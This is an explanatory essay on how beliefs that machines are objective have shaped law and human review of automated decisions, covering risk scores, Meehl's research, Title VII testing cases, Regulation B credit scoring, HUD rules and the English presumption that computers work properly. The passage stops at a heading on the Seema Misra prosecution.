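# How beliefs about machine objectivity enter law and affect human review of automated decisions

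## What it means to call a machine objective

Machine objectivity is the idea that a computer, a standardised test or a statistical score produces results free of the prejudice, fatigue and self-interest that can affect human judgment. It matters to law because legislators, judges and professional bodies decide how much checking an official decision needs, and may require less when they regard the result as neutral. In Australia, for instance, assessors who interview older people about home care can rarely override the funding level that an algorithm computes from the answers. Davy's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* attributes part of the appeal of such systems to a belief that machine thinking is less biased than human thinking.

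It is easy to show that people hold this belief, but harder to show that it causes weaker checks, because lawmakers usually have other reasons for weakening them. Checking costs money and takes time, officials treat similar cases differently, and statistical formulas often predict better than experts. The word "objectivity" adds to the difficulty. Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, a history of scientific illustration, called present usage "hopelessly but interestingly confused", since people apply the term to anything from reliable evidence to correct procedure to emotional detachment.

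### Four claims behind one word

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss a court date or default on a loan. Someone who calls it objective may mean that the same input always gives the same output, that the output is accurate, that it does not unfairly disadvantage a group, or that it contains no value choices. None of these properties guarantees any of the others.

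Consistency is the easiest form of objectivity for a machine to deliver. A fixed formula treats the same file the same way every time, which no panel of human assessors can promise, and it keeps two people with identical circumstances from getting different results because different officials handled their cases. But a formula can also be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) cites a distinction between the objectivity of a process and the objectivity of an outcome, and consistency belongs to the process.

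Objectivity in the sense of accuracy is a property of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* calls "objective" in this use a success word, because an objective claim correctly describes some aspect of the world. There is real evidence for believing that machines are objective in this sense. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points to a century of support, from parole studies in the 1920s to modern meta-analyses, for the psychologist Paul Meehl's thesis that statistical methods predict better than clinical judgment. This record is evidence against the view that agencies favour formulas out of mere superstition. But Recht notes that Meehl's problems involve a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and many official decisions are very different.

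People can also easily move from calling a machine accurate to making a larger claim about it. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) quotes a description of an algorithm for allocating job training that promised the "highest objectivity possible", meaning that its predictions would follow people's real chances on the labour market. The paper objects that such probabilities are constructions. They depend on the data and model the developers chose, and talk of "real chances" hides those choices.

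Fairness between groups is a separate question, and it has competing definitions. Predictive parity requires that, among people labelled high-risk, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend. Error rate balance requires that people who do not reoffend have the same chance of being wrongly labelled high-risk whatever their group, and that people who do reoffend have the same chance of being wrongly labelled low-risk. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) describes later work showing that a score cannot satisfy both definitions when the groups' reoffending rates differ. The developer then has to choose between them, and more data cannot settle that choice.

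The remaining claim is that a system contains no value choices at all. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, defines this precisely. An algorithm has an aim, such as ranking job applicants by qualification, and it is neutral only when no other value influences its output. He argues that most systems of any importance cannot meet this standard, because the aim does not settle how to pursue it. For example, a tool might sort foster children into low, medium and high risk of abuse if they go home. That aim does not determine whether high risk should start at 10%, 20%, 21% or 50%. Similarly, a single score for pre-trial detention might combine the chance of a new crime with the chance of missing court. If one defendant is slightly more likely than another to commit a crime but slightly less likely to miss court, their ranking depends on how much weight someone has decided to give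 a missed hearing relative to an offence.

Phillips-Brown distinguishes values that override a system's aim from values that supplement it where the aim doesn't settle what to do. Designers can avoid the first kind but not the second, so it makes little sense to object that a tool contains a value choice, though it makes sense to object to the particular choice. He also distinguishes neutrality from fairness. An employer who breaks a tie between equally qualified applicants in favour of a disadvantaged group is not neutral, but may be acting fairly. This matters for law because a legislature that treats a score as value-free leaves the choice of threshold and weights to whoever built it.

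### Mechanical objectivity

Most legal uses of "objective" draw on the ideal of mechanical objectivity, which is to reach a result by fixed procedure so that no person's judgment affects it. This is narrower than a claim that the result is true. Daston and Galison found the ideal in nineteenth-century scientific atlases, the collections of pictures from which scientists learned what the objects of their discipline looked like. Earlier atlas makers had selected and idealised their specimens and took pride in the judgment this required. From the middle of the century, many of their successors came to see such judgment as a temptation, and they turned to photographs and self-recording instruments because a machine could not interpret anything.

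They knew that this could make their images less accurate. In a chapter of *Objectivity in Science*, Galison (2015) describes the Leipzig physiologist Otto Funke, who drew the yellowed edges and bent corners he saw through his microscope although he knew that the optics and the sample had produced them. Early photographs often resembled their subjects less than paintings did, if only because painters had colour. Scientists prized photographs anyway because the camera seemed to record without human intervention. Daston and Galison conclude that "nonintervention, not verisimilitude" was the heart of the ideal. Scientists later also came to value trained judgment, an expert's learned ability to tell a real pattern from an artefact of the apparatus.

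The historian Theodore Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) gives the best-known explanation of why a government would want the same thing. It argues that officials turn to rules and numbers when others distrust them. A secure elite can justify a decision by citing its own judgment, but an agency vulnerable to criticism needs a procedure it can point to. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) restates the argument.

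His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A flood control act of 1936 required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise construction. Utilities and railroads, which disliked public competition, then attacked the Corps's figures in congressional hearings. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, had its own procedure for counting benefits. When both agencies wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, their procedures gave contradictory results because they reflected different choices about what to count. The fight lasted more than a decade. The government eventually introduced uniform methods, with academic economists to help apply them.

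Porter's argument does not depend on people believing that numbers are accurate. He suggests that expert tax officials using their own judgment might conceivably set fairer bills than the tax code does, but that hardly anyone would accept such a system, because citizens would soon suspect abuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case from the Nixon administration, which tied social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would come automatically instead of through political bargaining. The index rests on a contested assumption, that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her, but using it still took the annual decision away from politicians.

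### Two districts: an invented example

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol North more heavily and arrest 60 of the offenders there, compared with 30 in South. A developer trains a risk score on the arrest records, with district as the only input.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
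| Residents who offend | 100 | 100 |
| Offenders whom police arrest | 60 | 30 |
| Risk according to the score | 6% | 3% |
| Actual rate of offending | 10% | 10% |

The program assigns every North resident double the risk of every South resident on every run, so its scores are consistent, but they are wrong. Ordinary validation will not expose the error, because the developer checks the scores against the same kind of record that produced them. If policing stays the same, police will arrest 6% of North residents and 3% of South residents next year, as predicted.

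If an agency treats anyone at 5% or above as high-risk, it flags all 1,000 people in North, 900 of whom commit no offence, and nobody in South, where it misses 100 offenders. Using arrests to measure offending and setting the threshold at 5% are both value choices. A judge who relied on the same arrest records would err in the same direction, so the problem is not unique to machines.

Arrest histories also mislead, though less obviously. If each offence carries a 60% chance of arrest in North and 30% in South, three arrests take an average of five offences in North and ten in South. Of two people with identical records, the one from South has probably offended more. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, showed that adding neighbourhood to a model's inputs can therefore improve its predictions of arrest while worsening its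 predictions of crime. They tested this on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. Nobody can observe true offending, so they simulated it. Whether adding neighbourhood helped or hurt depended on how strongly they assumed it affects crime.

For some offences, reality resembles the example quite closely. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that measured actual speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after adjusting for actual speeding. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) found only modest bias in risk tools when it compared people with matching arrest records, but noted that matching on arrests takes the disputed point for granted. Its remedy was to estimate arrest rates from national surveys and divide arrests by them. In the invented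 districts, this gives 60 ÷ 0.6 and 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100 offenders each. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes, only figures on who gets arrested. They also studied data from COMPAS, a widely used American risk tool, and found that models of its type increased the racial bias already in the data.

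Unequal policing may distort arrest data less for violent crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reports limited evidence that it is not a major factor in arrests for violent offences, while *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* treats the question as unsettled. A score trained only on violent arrests might avoid much of this distortion, though one trained on drug arrests probably would not.

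### What a human reviewer can catch

Human review means that a person examines an individual automated decision and has the power to change it. An override is the power to replace the system's result with a different one. Human oversight is broader and covers any arrangement by which people monitor, correct or stop an automated system, including audits that don't examine individual cases.

A law can preserve individual review in full and still leave the worst error in the two districts uncorrected. A reviewer with one North resident's file can spot a wrong address or learn something the form had no box for, but can't learn from that file that most of South's offenders go unarrested. Correcting that error requires someone to compare the districts and someone with the authority to change the score.

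Human reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers have studied this bias in experiments since the 1990s. It can occur even when reviewers don't believe the system is objective. For example, a reviewer with sixty files to clear in a day may accept every score for lack of time, despite thinking poorly of the software.

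### Four ways into a legal text

Beliefs about machine objectivity enter law most directly through a presumption that a machine's output is correct. English courts have applied a rebuttable presumption that computers work properly, meaning that they accept this as true until someone produces evidence against it. The person who disputes the output must then provide that evidence, often without access to the machine. The presumption also covers less than it may appear to, since the computer in the invented example worked exactly as its developer intended.

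A legislature can instead favour statistical methods by letting a lender or employer do with a validated formula what it could not do on personal judgment. American law on employment tests and credit scores took steps in this direction. The effect of such a law depends on what counts as validation. The North and South score would pass if the test were how well it predicted arrests.

Legal definitions can also reflect a belief in machine objectivity, though less openly. Many legal protections apply only to solely automated decisions, which are made with no meaningful human involvement. They don't cover assistive tools, whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes. This distinction may instead reflect trust in people. Legislators who create a right against solely automated decisions plainly distrust those decisions, and they may exempt assisted ones because they trust the person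 who looks at the output. Automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine's output, weakens the basis for that trust.

Lastly, a rule can bind officials to the output. This removes their discretion, meaning their freedom to choose among lawful outcomes, and usually their power to override the output. Porter's explanation best fits this case, since a government may bind its officials because it suspects them of favouritism or generosity rather than because it admires the algorithm.

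### When to say that belief caused an exemption

A provision of one of these kinds does not reveal its own motive. Attributing an exemption from checking to a belief in machine objectivity requires answers to three questions:

1. Does the drafting history state the belief? Drafting history means the proposals, amendments, explanatory notes and debates that show how a legal text reached its final form.
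2. Did the drafters give other reasons, such as cost, delay, consistency or evidence that the method predicts better?
3. Did the exemption change when someone challenged the belief?

A clear statement in the record that a machine is objective is good evidence that this belief influenced the law, but the statement could use "objective" in any of its four senses. A minister who praises a tool for treating everyone alike has claimed that it is consistent, and may not have claimed that it is accurate. If the record doesn't mention objectivity, the belief may or may not have played a part. If the drafters gave other reasons, those might have been enough on their own, so the record can show at most that the belief contributed.

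The answer to the third question is the most informative and the easiest to misread. If lawmakers restore human checks soon after someone shows that the machine errs, the exemption probably depended on the belief that the machine was objective. It probably didn't if they keep the exemption and defend it on grounds of cost. Exemptions also survive through inertia, and lawmakers repeal them for unrelated reasons, so it matters both when lawmakers act and what reasons they give.

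The Flood Control Act of 1936 shows how the answers can differ. It imposed a numerical test rather than exempting decisions from review, but the same reasoning applies. Critics challenged the Corps's numbers for years. If faith in those numbers had been the main support for the requirement, the requirement should have weakened. Instead, officials wrote more detailed rules for calculating the numbers. On Porter's evidence, distrust of the agencies explains that response better than confidence in the arithmetic does.

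## Tests and credit scores gain favoured treatment in American law, 1954 to 1976

American lawmakers began to give tests and formulas special treatment in the 1960s, after psychologists had spent decades comparing formulas with experts. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl gathered studies in which a professional and a formula had predicted the same outcomes. He counted between 16 and 20, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the professional or better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces this tally and Meehl's accounts of several studies.

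One study followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted each student's grades by putting their school rank and aptitude score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, saw the same two numbers plus further test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page form, and also interviewed the student. The clerk's predictions correlated with men's grades at 0.45 and with women's at 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. The counsellors' predictions correlated at 0.35 and 0.69. These differences are too small to show that the equation was better, but the counsellors' extra information and training did not visibly improve their predictions.

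A study of 1,000 parole cases in Illinois gave a more mixed result. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors favoured each prisoner. His predictions of success were right 76% of the time, slightly worse than those of two prison psychiatrists (85% and 80%). His predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists, even though they could set doubtful cases aside. Meehl called the 21 factors "objective", which probably meant little more than that a clerk could copy a fact such as the nationality of the prisoner's father, one of the 21, from a file without exercising judgment.

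Meehl also had early evidence about people revising a formula's predictions. In a study of 543 college entrants, counsellors who knew an equation's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than the equation alone, though the result was only borderline significant. Counsellors who were poor predictors did improve to the level of the good ones when they had the statistical table. If people generally do worse than the formula they revise, overrides make the average decision worse, and a legislature could restrict them for that reason without believing that formulas are neutral.

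Meehl drew this conclusion cautiously. Almost all the studies tested predictions of success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. He often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested an equation on the same cases they used to build it, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Later work still supported him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, the choice of method made little difference, except that the formula was cheaper.

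In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl describe the statistical method as "a formal, algorithmic, objective procedure". This is mechanical objectivity, supported by good evidence that the method is accurate. But the comparisons behind that evidence measured how often predictions came true, and a formula that marked prisoners down for having a foreign father could do well on that measure. The comparisons could not show whether a test was fair to Black job applicants, the question Congress faced in 1964.

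### The Tower amendment

While the Senate was debating Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination in employment, a case from Illinois alarmed several senators. Leon Myart, a Black applicant for a technical job at Motorola, had taken a general ability test on which the company required a score of six. A Motorola witness testified that he had recorded Myart's score as four. Motorola never produced the test paper, according to the Illinois Supreme Court opinion in the Caselaw Access Project, and a hearing examiner for the state's fair employment commission inferred that the paper would have contradicted the company.

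The examiner then ruled on the test, though neither side had asked him to. He called it "obsolete" because its makers had based its norms on "advantaged groups", and he ordered Motorola to stop using it. He wrote that any replacement had to "reflect and equate inequalities and environmental factors" among disadvantaged groups. The U.S. Supreme Court's later opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power* lists eight senators who feared that Title VII might lead to similar rulings.

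Clifford Case of New Jersey, a supporter of the bill, tried to reassure them with a memorandum he had commissioned, printed in the Congressional Record (1964) for 26 March. According to the memorandum, the new federal commission would have no power to issue orders, and no court could read Title VII as requiring an employer to lower its job qualifications because fewer Black applicants met them. For example, a company could still require its engineers to have doctorates.

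John Tower of Texas proposed an amendment to protect "professionally developed ability tests". Case objected that it would let an employer give any such test, "whether it was a good test or not". The Senate rejected the amendment on 11 June by 49 votes to 38, as Voteview's *Key Vote 88th Congress* records. Two days later Tower offered a substitute. Hubert Humphrey, who had opposed the first version, said both sides had examined the new one and found it consistent with the purpose of Title VII. The Senate adopted the substitute, which became section 703(h). It lets an employer act on the results of a professionally developed ability test if the test "is not designed, intended or used to discriminate".

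The speeches that the Court quotes in *Griggs*, and Case's memorandum, contain almost nothing to suggest that the senators protected tests because they thought them objective. Nobody in them argues that a test is free of prejudice or cites research like Meehl's. They argue about an employer's freedom to choose qualified workers and about whether the government would force companies to hire unqualified ones. The phrase "professionally developed" does express some trust, but in the people who write tests. A belief that tests were neutral may have made the compromise easier to accept, but these passages are weak evidence for it.

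A standardised test relies on someone to record the score correctly, and the Motorola case was about whether that had happened. The Illinois commission found that the company had falsified the score, but in 1966 the state's supreme court reversed the judgment against Motorola, as Leagle's summary shows.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power ran a generating station in North Carolina where 14 of the 95 employees were Black. Until 1965 it had employed Black workers only in the labour department, where every job paid less than any job elsewhere in the plant. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it began to require new employees outside that department to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. Soon afterwards it let existing employees without diplomas qualify for a transfer by passing a general intelligence test and a test of mechanical comprehension. It set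 the pass mark near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

Duke Power had not studied whether these scores were related to the work. A vice-president testified that the company expected the requirements to raise the general quality of the workforce. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions. In a separate case, federal officials had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included both of Duke Power's.

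The Court of Appeals upheld the requirements because it found no intent to discriminate. In 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment without dissent. It held that if a hiring practice excludes Black applicants, the employer, whatever its intentions, must show that the practice is related to job performance. Under this doctrine, which lawyers call disparate-impact liability, a rule that is neutral on its face can be unlawful because of its effects.

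Duke Power answered that section 703(h) specifically allowed its tests. The Court instead adopted the reading of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII. In its 1966 guidelines, the agency had interpreted a "professionally developed ability test" as one that fairly measures the skills a particular job requires, and said that a test maker's claim to expertise was not enough by itself. By 1970 the agency was demanding data showing that a test predicted important parts of the work. The Court said employers could still use tests, but could not give them "controlling force" without evidence that they reasonably measured job performance.

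It is debatable whether the Senate meant this in 1964. In the Court's favour, the senators who defended testing nearly always described tests of job qualifications. The Court adds in a footnote that Tower's rejected text also referred to tests designed to predict whether someone suited the particular business. But Case also assured employers in his memorandum that they would stay free to decide what qualifications a job needs, and in another memorandum he and Joseph Clark told them that they could set qualifications as high as they liked. The Court saw no conflict between these statements and its ruling. The record supports the view that senators had job-related tests in mind, but it gives less support to requiring employers to prove that a test is related to the job.

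The clause's sponsor had written it to protect tests, but employers who relied on it now needed evidence. The Court enforced this requirement in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), where an employer had hired a psychologist shortly before trial to validate its tests. The psychologist compared workers' scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had applied. If supervisors favour white workers, a test that white workers pass more often will appear to predict good work, a problem that also arises with arrest records.

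### How a credit score may use age

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited credit discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Under the statute, however, a lender may use an "empirically derived" credit system that considers age if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". The Federal Reserve had to define those terms, and did so in Regulation B.

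The regulation, in the text that Lexaris reproduces, describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. To count as empirically derived and statistically sound, a system must also be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period. Its developers must have built it to serve the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts, and used accepted statistical methods to develop and validate it. The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it when its predictions deteriorate. A lender that buys a system from someone else must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them.

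Regulation B classifies every other method as a judgmental system. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that a lender may automate its decisions with a system that fails the statistical test, but the regulation then treats that system as judgmental. An unvalidated computer program therefore has the same legal status as a loan officer's opinion. The drafters gave the advantage only to methods with statistical proof.

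The advantage is easiest to see in an invented scorecard. Suppose a lender's records show the default rates below, and a statistician converts them into points.

| Applicant's age | Default rate | Points the data suggest | Points the lender must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 12% | 5 | 5 |
| 25 to 44 | 7% | 15 | 15 |
| 45 to 61 | 4% | 25 | 25 |
| 62 and over | 7% | 15 | At least 25 |

A lender using a validated system can give a 23-year-old 20 points fewer than a 50-year-old solely because of age, but a loan officer who turned the same person down for being 23 would break the law. In a judgmental system, age can only help to establish some other relevant fact, such as whether a 60-year-old applicant will retire before the loan ends and, if so, still have enough income to repay it.

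The last row shows a limit on this favoured treatment. Neither method may count old age against applicants aged 62 or over, and under the official commentary a scorecard must give them at least as many points for age as the younger age group that receives the most. This applies even if the lender's validated data show that older applicants default more often. Age is also the only protected trait that a scoring system may take into account (Federal Reserve, 2010), so a lender could not use sex or religion even if it predicted default perfectly.

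These limits suggest that the 1976 rule did not rest on simple faith in machines. Lawmakers who regarded validated scores as neutral in every sense would have had little reason to protect older applicants from them. According to a trade-press history by BankersOnline, the drafters had to work out how to ensure fair treatment while supporting sound credit decisions, at a time when credit scoring was still fairly new. This retrospective account is weaker evidence than a committee report would be, but it fits the text they produced. Congress granted a limited permission on the basis of accuracy, and put other values above accuracy where it chose to.

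### When proof of validity is a good reason

There are good reasons for a rule that favours a formula only when it is proved valid. A lender can compare a scorecard's predictions with what borrowers later did, and a regulator can ask to see the comparison. A loan officer's hunch that young people are unreliable is much harder to test, because the officer may apply it to some customers and not others. Meehl's evidence also suggests that banning the formula and keeping the hunch would make predictions worse. The law can therefore reasonably treat the two methods differently, even if neither is neutral.

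A credit scoring system can be called "validated" on the basis of different kinds of proof. A lender sees repayment only from people it lent to, so if its officers turned away reliable applicants from one neighbourhood for years, its records contain few of the repayments that would expose the mistake. Regulation B requires accepted statistical methods, which may include a correction for this, but it does not require an official to approve the system before the lender uses it. Even perfect validation would not settle whether it is fair for a careful 23-year-old to lose points because other people of that age defaulted.

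Regulation B permits credit scores to use age only under strict conditions. BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* notes that scores from credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's borrowing, leave age out, and that this made their development and use possible. Bureau scores therefore do not have to meet Regulation B's definition, including its validation requirements.

Until 2026, lenders using such scores were also subject to an "effects test", which Regulation B had contained since 1977. Under this test, a lender whose score excluded a protected group more often than others might have to justify the score, whether or not it used age. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* quotes the test's opening, which attributes the idea to Congress. The passage then cites *Griggs* and *Albemarle*.

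### The housing department's proposed defence for algorithms

In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to extend the idea of a validated formula much further. HUD enforces the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages as well as sales and rentals. Under HUD's 2013 rule, a plaintiff bringing a disparate-impact claim first shows that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then justify the practice, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The 2019 proposal would have given defendants who used a model, such as a risk-assessment algorithm, three ways to defeat a claim.

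A defendant could identify the model's inputs and show that none was a close substitute for a protected trait and that the model predicted credit risk or something similar. It could instead show that a recognised third party had produced the model and that the defendant was using it as that party intended. Or it could rely on a neutral expert who had found that the model was "empirically derived" and statistically sound, and that none of its inputs was a close substitute for a protected trait.

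The expert defence borrowed its wording from Regulation B but used it for a different purpose. In credit law, that wording let a lender consider one trait, within limits, but did not protect the lender from a claim about the score's effects. In HUD's version, it would have defeated such a claim. Checking inputs one at a time is also a poor test of a model that combines many of them. Postcode, shopping habits and type of phone may each be only loosely related to race but together predict it well.

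The third-party defence was weaker still, because the defendant did not need to show that the model worked. Case had objected to Tower's first amendment on nearly the same ground, and under the 1966 employment guidelines a maker's credentials were not enough to justify a test. HUD argued that a plaintiff should sue whoever designed a model rather than a business that merely used it, and that models could help underserved communities get credit. Neither argument requires a belief that algorithms are neutral, but a defence that ends a case before anyone examines the alternatives makes most sense if one already trusts the model.

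HUD dropped the three defences from its final rule of September 2020, about a year after proposing them, saying it was premature to address algorithms directly while the law on them was still developing. It replaced them with a broader defence, which covered any practice intended to predict an outcome, provided that the predicted outcome had no disparate impact. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 standard in 2023.

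### Housing and credit rules in late 2026

The present federal retreat from disparate impact goes further than the 2019 proposal and relies on different arguments. In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulation and leave the matter to the courts. In August it proposed removing similar provisions from its rules for organisations that receive its funding (HUD, 2026). It argued that the law underlying those rules prohibits only intentional discrimination, that liability for effects pushes organisations towards racial balancing, and that compliance is expensive. It also quoted the complaint in a presidential order of April 2025 that such liability keeps employers from using "bona fide job-oriented evaluations". Senators had voiced much the same fear about Motorola in 1964. HUD's case does not depend on scores or algorithms being objective.

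HUD had not finalized its January proposal when it published the August supplement. Even a final rule would leave in place the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*, which, according to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, confirmed that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Courts would then have to decide without HUD's framework what a lender or landlord must prove about a model.

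In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve for most lenders, published a rule that removes the regulation's effects test. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The bureau mainly argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other statutes. Four organisations, among them the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued in May. They argue that the words "on the basis of" already cover effects, and they rely on *Griggs*, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026).

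The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending, so it took effect on 21 July. Both sides have until 12 January 2027 to finish their written arguments, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts that the loser will appeal. In employment, by contrast, Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, so no agency can repeal it.

Validated systems still have special permission to use age, under the same conditions. But a lender whose score leaves age out now has no duty under Regulation B to validate the score or justify its effects on protected groups. Other law may still require the lender to do so. Mortgage lenders remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, and NFHA (2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending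 and housing.

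## English courts presume that computers work, 1984 to 2026

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was working before English criminal courts could admit documents it had produced. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working unless someone produces evidence that it was not. This presumption helps anyone who relies on a computer, even without proof that it worked, whereas American credit law gave its advantage only to formulas backed by statistical proof.

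### What section 69 required

A party who wanted to use a statement in a computer-produced document had to show two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The second was that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document or its accuracy. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces this statutory wording, which plainly expresses distrust of machines.

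The courts made the test easy to pass. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, a store detective had searched the till rolls and found no record that anyone had paid for the goods. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted evidence about the tills from the detective. A witness had to be familiar with how the machine was used, but did not have to be a computer expert. The Act also let a responsible person sign a certificate instead of coming to court.

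Four years later, in *DPP v McKeown*, the same court considered a breath-testing machine whose clock was wrong by more than an hour. It reasonably ruled the printout admissible because the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading. But Lord Hoffmann added that one needs "no expertise in electronics" to know whether a computer is working properly. That is true when a machine jams or prints nonsense, but not when it prints a plausible wrong number.

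### Why the Law Commission wanted it repealed

The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, had proposed repealing section 69 in a 1995 consultation paper. It confirmed the proposal in a 1997 report, *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings: Hearsay and Related Topics*, concluding that the section served "no useful purpose".

Several of its complaints were practical. Computers were becoming too complicated for anyone to realistically examine and certify everything they did. A business that received a computer document from another firm could not vouch for that firm's machine. The section was also inconsistent, since it covered a printout that a party put before the court but not the same printout when an expert used it to reach an opinion. And as computer evidence grew, prosecutors had to meet the requirement more often. None of these complaints depends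 on a belief that computers are usually right. The first could equally support a stricter rule, because a system too complicated to certify may also make mistakes that go unnoticed.

The Commission's other argument did depend on a belief about machines. It relied on the law professor Colin Tapper's remark that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from someone typing in wrong data. If that were so, section 69 would be useless, because obvious faults would need no certificate and a certificate that the machine was working would not reveal typing errors. The argument leaves out software that takes correct data and produces a wrong result with no obvious sign of error.

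The Commission expected courts to fall back on an older rule in place of section 69, that they "will presume that mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary. English judges had applied this rule to devices such as traffic lights and speedometers, and the Commission took "mechanical instruments" to include computers. The lawyer Stephen Mason, who co-edits a practitioners' text on electronic evidence and has argued against the presumption since 2010, objects that the presumption does not account for the difference between hardware and software. Most computer failures are software failures. A speedometer with a worn part tends to misread on every journey, so its owner has a fair chance of noticing. A program can handle a million transactions correctly and fail on the next because two events happened in an unusual order.

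The Commission foresaw the difficulty for defendants. It asked how realistic it was to expect the defence to produce evidence "without any knowledge of the working of the machine", and answered that very little evidence might be enough to rebut the presumption where a defendant could not be expected to produce more. Besides its prediction about how computers fail, it made one about how judges would behave. It believed that courts would not let anyone be convicted merely for failing to produce evidence they had no means of getting, and the great majority of those who replied to its consultation agreed.

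James Christie, a critic of the reform whom Mason quotes, compared the consultation paper and the report with the articles they cite. He concludes that the Commission "misunderstood, or misrepresented" its main sources, and that the experts it named had all wanted courts to focus on whether computer evidence was reliable. Mason goes further and asks why the Commission misrepresented them. Christie's evidence, at least as Mason presents it, is equally consistent with an honest misreading. Mason also reports that the Crown Prosecution Service, its director and the Post Office all wanted section 69 repealed. Those bodies prosecuted people, so the section was a burden to them whatever they thought of computers.

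The drafting history therefore records a belief about machines, which the Senate's debate over Tower's amendment hardly did. The belief was that computers seldom go wrong without anyone noticing, which concerns their accuracy rather than their neutrality. The practical complaints about section 69 might have led to its repeal without this belief. They explain less well why the Commission wanted nothing put in its place, since a lighter test would have resolved most of the complaints.

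### How the presumption works

Section 60 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 repealed section 69, and the change took effect in 2000. The prosecution can now present a computer record without offering any evidence about the computer. If the defendant produces evidence that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was working.

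Although this formally requires little of the defendant, the other side usually has the evidence of a fault, in its error logs, bug reports and records of engineers' changes. To get those files, the defendant has to persuade a judge that they are relevant. The best way to do that would be to point to a fault, but the defendant needs the files to find one.

A system's general reliability is also a poor guide to whether it was right in a particular case. A hypothetical accounting system serves 10,000 branches, each of which produces one set of accounts a month. A bug creates a false shortfall in one set out of every thousand, so the system is right 99.9% of the time but still produces ten false shortfalls a month, or 120 a year. If dishonest staff cause another 120 shortfalls a year, half of all the shortfalls are false. A witness could honestly tell a jury that thousands of branches use the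 system without trouble, but this would be almost irrelevant because the prosecutor looks only at branches with shortfalls.

### The prosecution of Seema Misra

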